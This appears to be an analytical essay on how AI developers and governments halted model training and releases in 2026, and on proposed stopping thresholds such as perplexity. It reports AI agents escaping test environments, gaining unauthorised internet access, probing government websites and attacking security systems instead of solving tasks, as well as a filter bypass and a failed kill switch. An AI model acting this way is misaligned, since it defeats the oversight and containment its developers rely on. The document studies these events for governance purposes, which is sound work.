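Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the government ordered the company to take it down. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Officials pointed to a demonstrated way round these filters but, as Perez recounts, published neither the order nor its legal basis. An executive order from the week before recognised the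 risks of advanced models but named no one who could order a halt.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. A published threshold would have given outsiders a way to judge these objections. If the government had said it would act when a model gave the public dangerous help that no other public model gave, the objection about comparable models would have settled the matter if it was true. Without a published threshold, the two sides could not agree on what they had to prove.

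The halt ended in a more orderly way than it began. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and access returned in stages. Perez notes that existing legal provisions on stopping AI contain almost nothing on such staged, evidence-based reopening. However, blocking one known bypass gives little evidence about whether undiscovered ones would work.

A developer would have struggled to predict the government's next move. In the same month, OpenAI objected but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

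### OpenAI's summer pause and the Astra threshold

Press reports disagree about when OpenAI paused and how much it stopped. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* said the company was pausing some model work, as if the pause were just beginning. In its own post that day, OpenAI said the two-week pause was over and smaller training runs were already under way. Condon dates the first pause to July, before OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so the July security incident must have prompted it.

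A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused" after the incident. OpenAI's posts describe a narrower halt, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release and the research work with code and internet tools described earlier. The posts agree with each other and are more specific than the spokesperson's remark, so they are better evidence of what was paused.

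The finding on Astra then prolonged the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also treats the slowdown as the framework taking effect and asks whether it will hold under commercial pressure.

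OpenAI's halt is the best example of a published threshold influencing a halt, but much still depended on judgement. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra had reached that level. The restart may have been justified if the new safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI drew up the requirements during the halt and judged for itself that it had met them.

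The agents that caused the July incident also ran on models below the Critical level, since Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, took no part in it. A capability threshold set for the most powerful models will not stop a weaker model that would break out of its test environment.

OpenAI later tested that willingness by giving models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and checking whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra was safer than Sol on this measure but more dangerous on the other, so a rule that used only one of them would have been misleading.

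A developer could set a stopping threshold on this second measure, for example by halting training if a model makes even one attempt. The test would need to be large, because finding no attempts in 300 independent trials shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the model's true rate is below about 1 per cent. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 similar tasks would produce about 1,000 attempts.

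### Anthropic's pause during August

Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On August 14, however, the company had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios contrasted this confidence with OpenAI's decision to slow down.

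If the pause lasted at least three weeks and fell between late July and the end of August, it was under way on August 14. Both statements can still be true if the August one meant only that Anthropic did not have to pause. In that case, its leaders chose to be more cautious than its policy required. The company had dropped the implied commitment to pause from that policy in February.

This is good evidence that judgement can be stricter than a written rule. It also shows how little outsiders can learn from a company's statements about its own policy. For at least two weeks, readers of the August 14 statement could reasonably have thought Anthropic's training was continuing as normal.

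Anthropic also described new controls. One system scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan does not report any test that these controls had to pass before training could resume.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September. Condon reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, but a model's separate escape on September 20 is the likelier cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to that escape. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also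 attributes the pause to a model that got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

That escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter requirements. The model may not have been part of that run, but it escaped from a research environment after the company had spent weeks strengthening those environments. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's judgement in August about when to resume was strict enough.

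The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. This condition depends on the confidence of the company's leaders, so an outsider cannot check whether they have met it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, had already complained that employees decided how quickly to resume training after the July incident, with only part of the problem fixed. The coalition argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's safety decisions should be accountable for such choices.

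In both July and September, the trigger could have been an event instead of a numerical threshold. OpenAI could have stated in June that it would halt training on all models of the same class if a model gained unauthorised internet access, and resume only after an outside reviewer confirmed the repair. Its existing 30-minute alert rule pauses only the activity that raised the alarm.

The wording of such a rule would matter. Axios reports that Anthropic staff had accidentally given the models internet access during testing. A rule that applied whenever a model was online would treat this mistake as an escape, while a rule limited to deliberate escapes would require people to establish whether the model had acted deliberately. A written trigger also helps only if the means of stopping the model works, and OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, according to TechSpot's headline.

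### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

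This halt comes closer to an if-then commitment than the other pauses without a set level. Anthropic set a standard, found that it fell short and postponed the next step. It also named a minimum length for the delay and a date for deciding again, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. But it announced the delay only after making the decision, and it has described the standard in general terms, without a measure or a level. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the model's security reached the standard or Anthropic relaxed the standard.

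Readers of StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. A third pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers to safety work. Outsiders can't easily test the suspicion, because a company can keep its computers busy during a pause in pretraining.

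Amodei called the delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by 12 weeks, a six-week delay would halve the lead. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's share price is weak evidence of how much a delay harms a company, particularly one that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.

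### Two readings of the halts

On a favourable reading, judgement worked, because OpenAI and Anthropic each halted training twice when no published rule required it. They knew more about their models than any outsider and could stop work that a capability threshold would have allowed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described OpenAI's August pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. This is a good argument against setting the length of a halt in advance, since a repair may take two days or two months, but a weaker one against setting the standard that the repair must meet.

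On a less favourable reading, the companies stopped late and unpredictably. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped the next pause would come before a loss of control.

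The timing of the halts supports Adler's criticism. Three of the four voluntary halts without a published threshold followed incidents, and he made the criticism before the last two halts on the list. OpenAI's September pause repeated the pattern he had criticized. His criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's November delay, which came before any known harm but was no easier to predict or verify.

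It is also unclear how far the companies acted on their own judgement. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to help create a way to slow development, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Outside criticism often preceded a halt in the public-sector cases described earlier, whereas here some of the pressure came from employees, who could see the problem sooner than the public could.

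A list of halts omits the occasions when a company should have stopped and did not. By mid-August, every major AI developer had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios. By early September, Nolan could name only two that had disclosed a pause in training. Some of the others may have paused privately or had incidents too minor to justify a pause. But the favourable view of judgement is based on the companies that stopped, and judgement would look worse if several others had equally good reasons to stop and carried on.

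The less favourable reading fits the timing better, but it does not show that the thresholds then in force would have worked better than judgement. Only OpenAI's Critical level is known to have contributed to a halt, and it would not have stopped the July incident. The companies' judgement was often late, and their published thresholds mostly measured something other than what went wrong. A predictable system would therefore need new measures of how models behave and how well developers can contain them, as well as firmer promises about existing measures.

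### Proposals for shared levels

A developer that stops alone may fall behind, so both companies have proposed limits that would apply to everyone. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His plan included evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checkpoints tied to models' capabilities. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day, but objects that proposals about the pace of development do not settle the legal and practical conditions for stopping a system already in operation.

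In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should set its own pace and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The leader keeps its lead if every developer waits the same number of weeks, but if every developer must stop at the same level of capability, the leader stops first and the others catch up. Karpf's suspicion that a slowdown would benefit the leader therefore applies more strongly to shared delays than to shared thresholds.

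Nine days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents, under complementary national and international standards. A shared stopping rule requires common measurements, but developers would still have to agree on a threshold and on what happens when a model reaches it.

#### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

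In his November essay, Amodei went further and outlined legislation. One of its five principles would stop developers from training or releasing a model past set capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. This rule would have the same structure as the if-then commitments in the developers' own frameworks, but with the force of law. Lawmakers would have to decide which capabilities count, where each threshold lies and how much improvement is enough. Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, so that developers would no longer control the measurement.

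Another of Amodei's principles is to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how fast development already is. Suppose each new model helps build the next, and work on the next cannot start until the wait is over.

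| Time to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait has little effect when each model takes half a year, but it cuts the number of models produced by two-thirds when each takes a week. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 models a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the work became. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

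A waiting period avoids the hardest part of setting a threshold, which is measuring how dangerous a model is. Someone still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and a developer that wanted to avoid the wait could describe its new model as a minor update. A developer could also let the time pass and then continue as before, unless there is a list of tests to complete by the fourteenth day and someone has the power to extend the period.

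#### OpenAI's use of perplexity

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own capabilities grew. At each threshold, developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before going further. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold.

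Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

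Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He says that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help its competitors, and wants developers to compare theirs.

Perplexity has two practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during pretraining, whereas many capability tests need a finished model. It also tends to fall smoothly as training proceeds, so a company could forecast when perplexity would reach a given level and prepare its safeguards in time. That would provide some of the predictability Adler wanted.

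Comparing perplexity figures between companies is harder, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are about 4.95 and 4.0. A rule that required a pause below 4.5 would stop only the second developer. Measuring prediction per character would remove this difference, but developers would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

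A more serious objection is that perplexity may not reflect what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains that it describes the base model, before later training turns it into an agent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic traced part of the summer's trouble to their reinforcement learning environments. A model can learn to cheat or break into other systems at that stage without changing its base model's perplexity. A fixed perplexity threshold would also give developers a reason to shift more of their effort to later training.

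Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commentator at the evaluator METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing but considers it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so capabilities would rise unnoticed under a limit on computing. Perplexity would reflect many of these gains.

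No particular perplexity marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers would have to record the perplexity at which earlier models gained worrying abilities and then choose a threshold for the next ones. OpenAI's limits are relative to people, but perplexity does not directly show how a model compares with them. Language models much weaker than today's could already predict text better than humans.

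The first check OpenAI proposes would test whether people can monitor a model adequately, which is closer to what went wrong in the summer than a test of prediction or hacking skill would be. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check. It adds that an agreement would be clearer if it named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

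In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if developers decide when to raise their own limits, but too harsh if an independent body decides, because a limit can change and still hold for the months in which it matters. Google DeepMind can already reset its own alert thresholds, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times. If each company could raise a limit once it felt confident, the decision would stay with the same people who made it in August and September.
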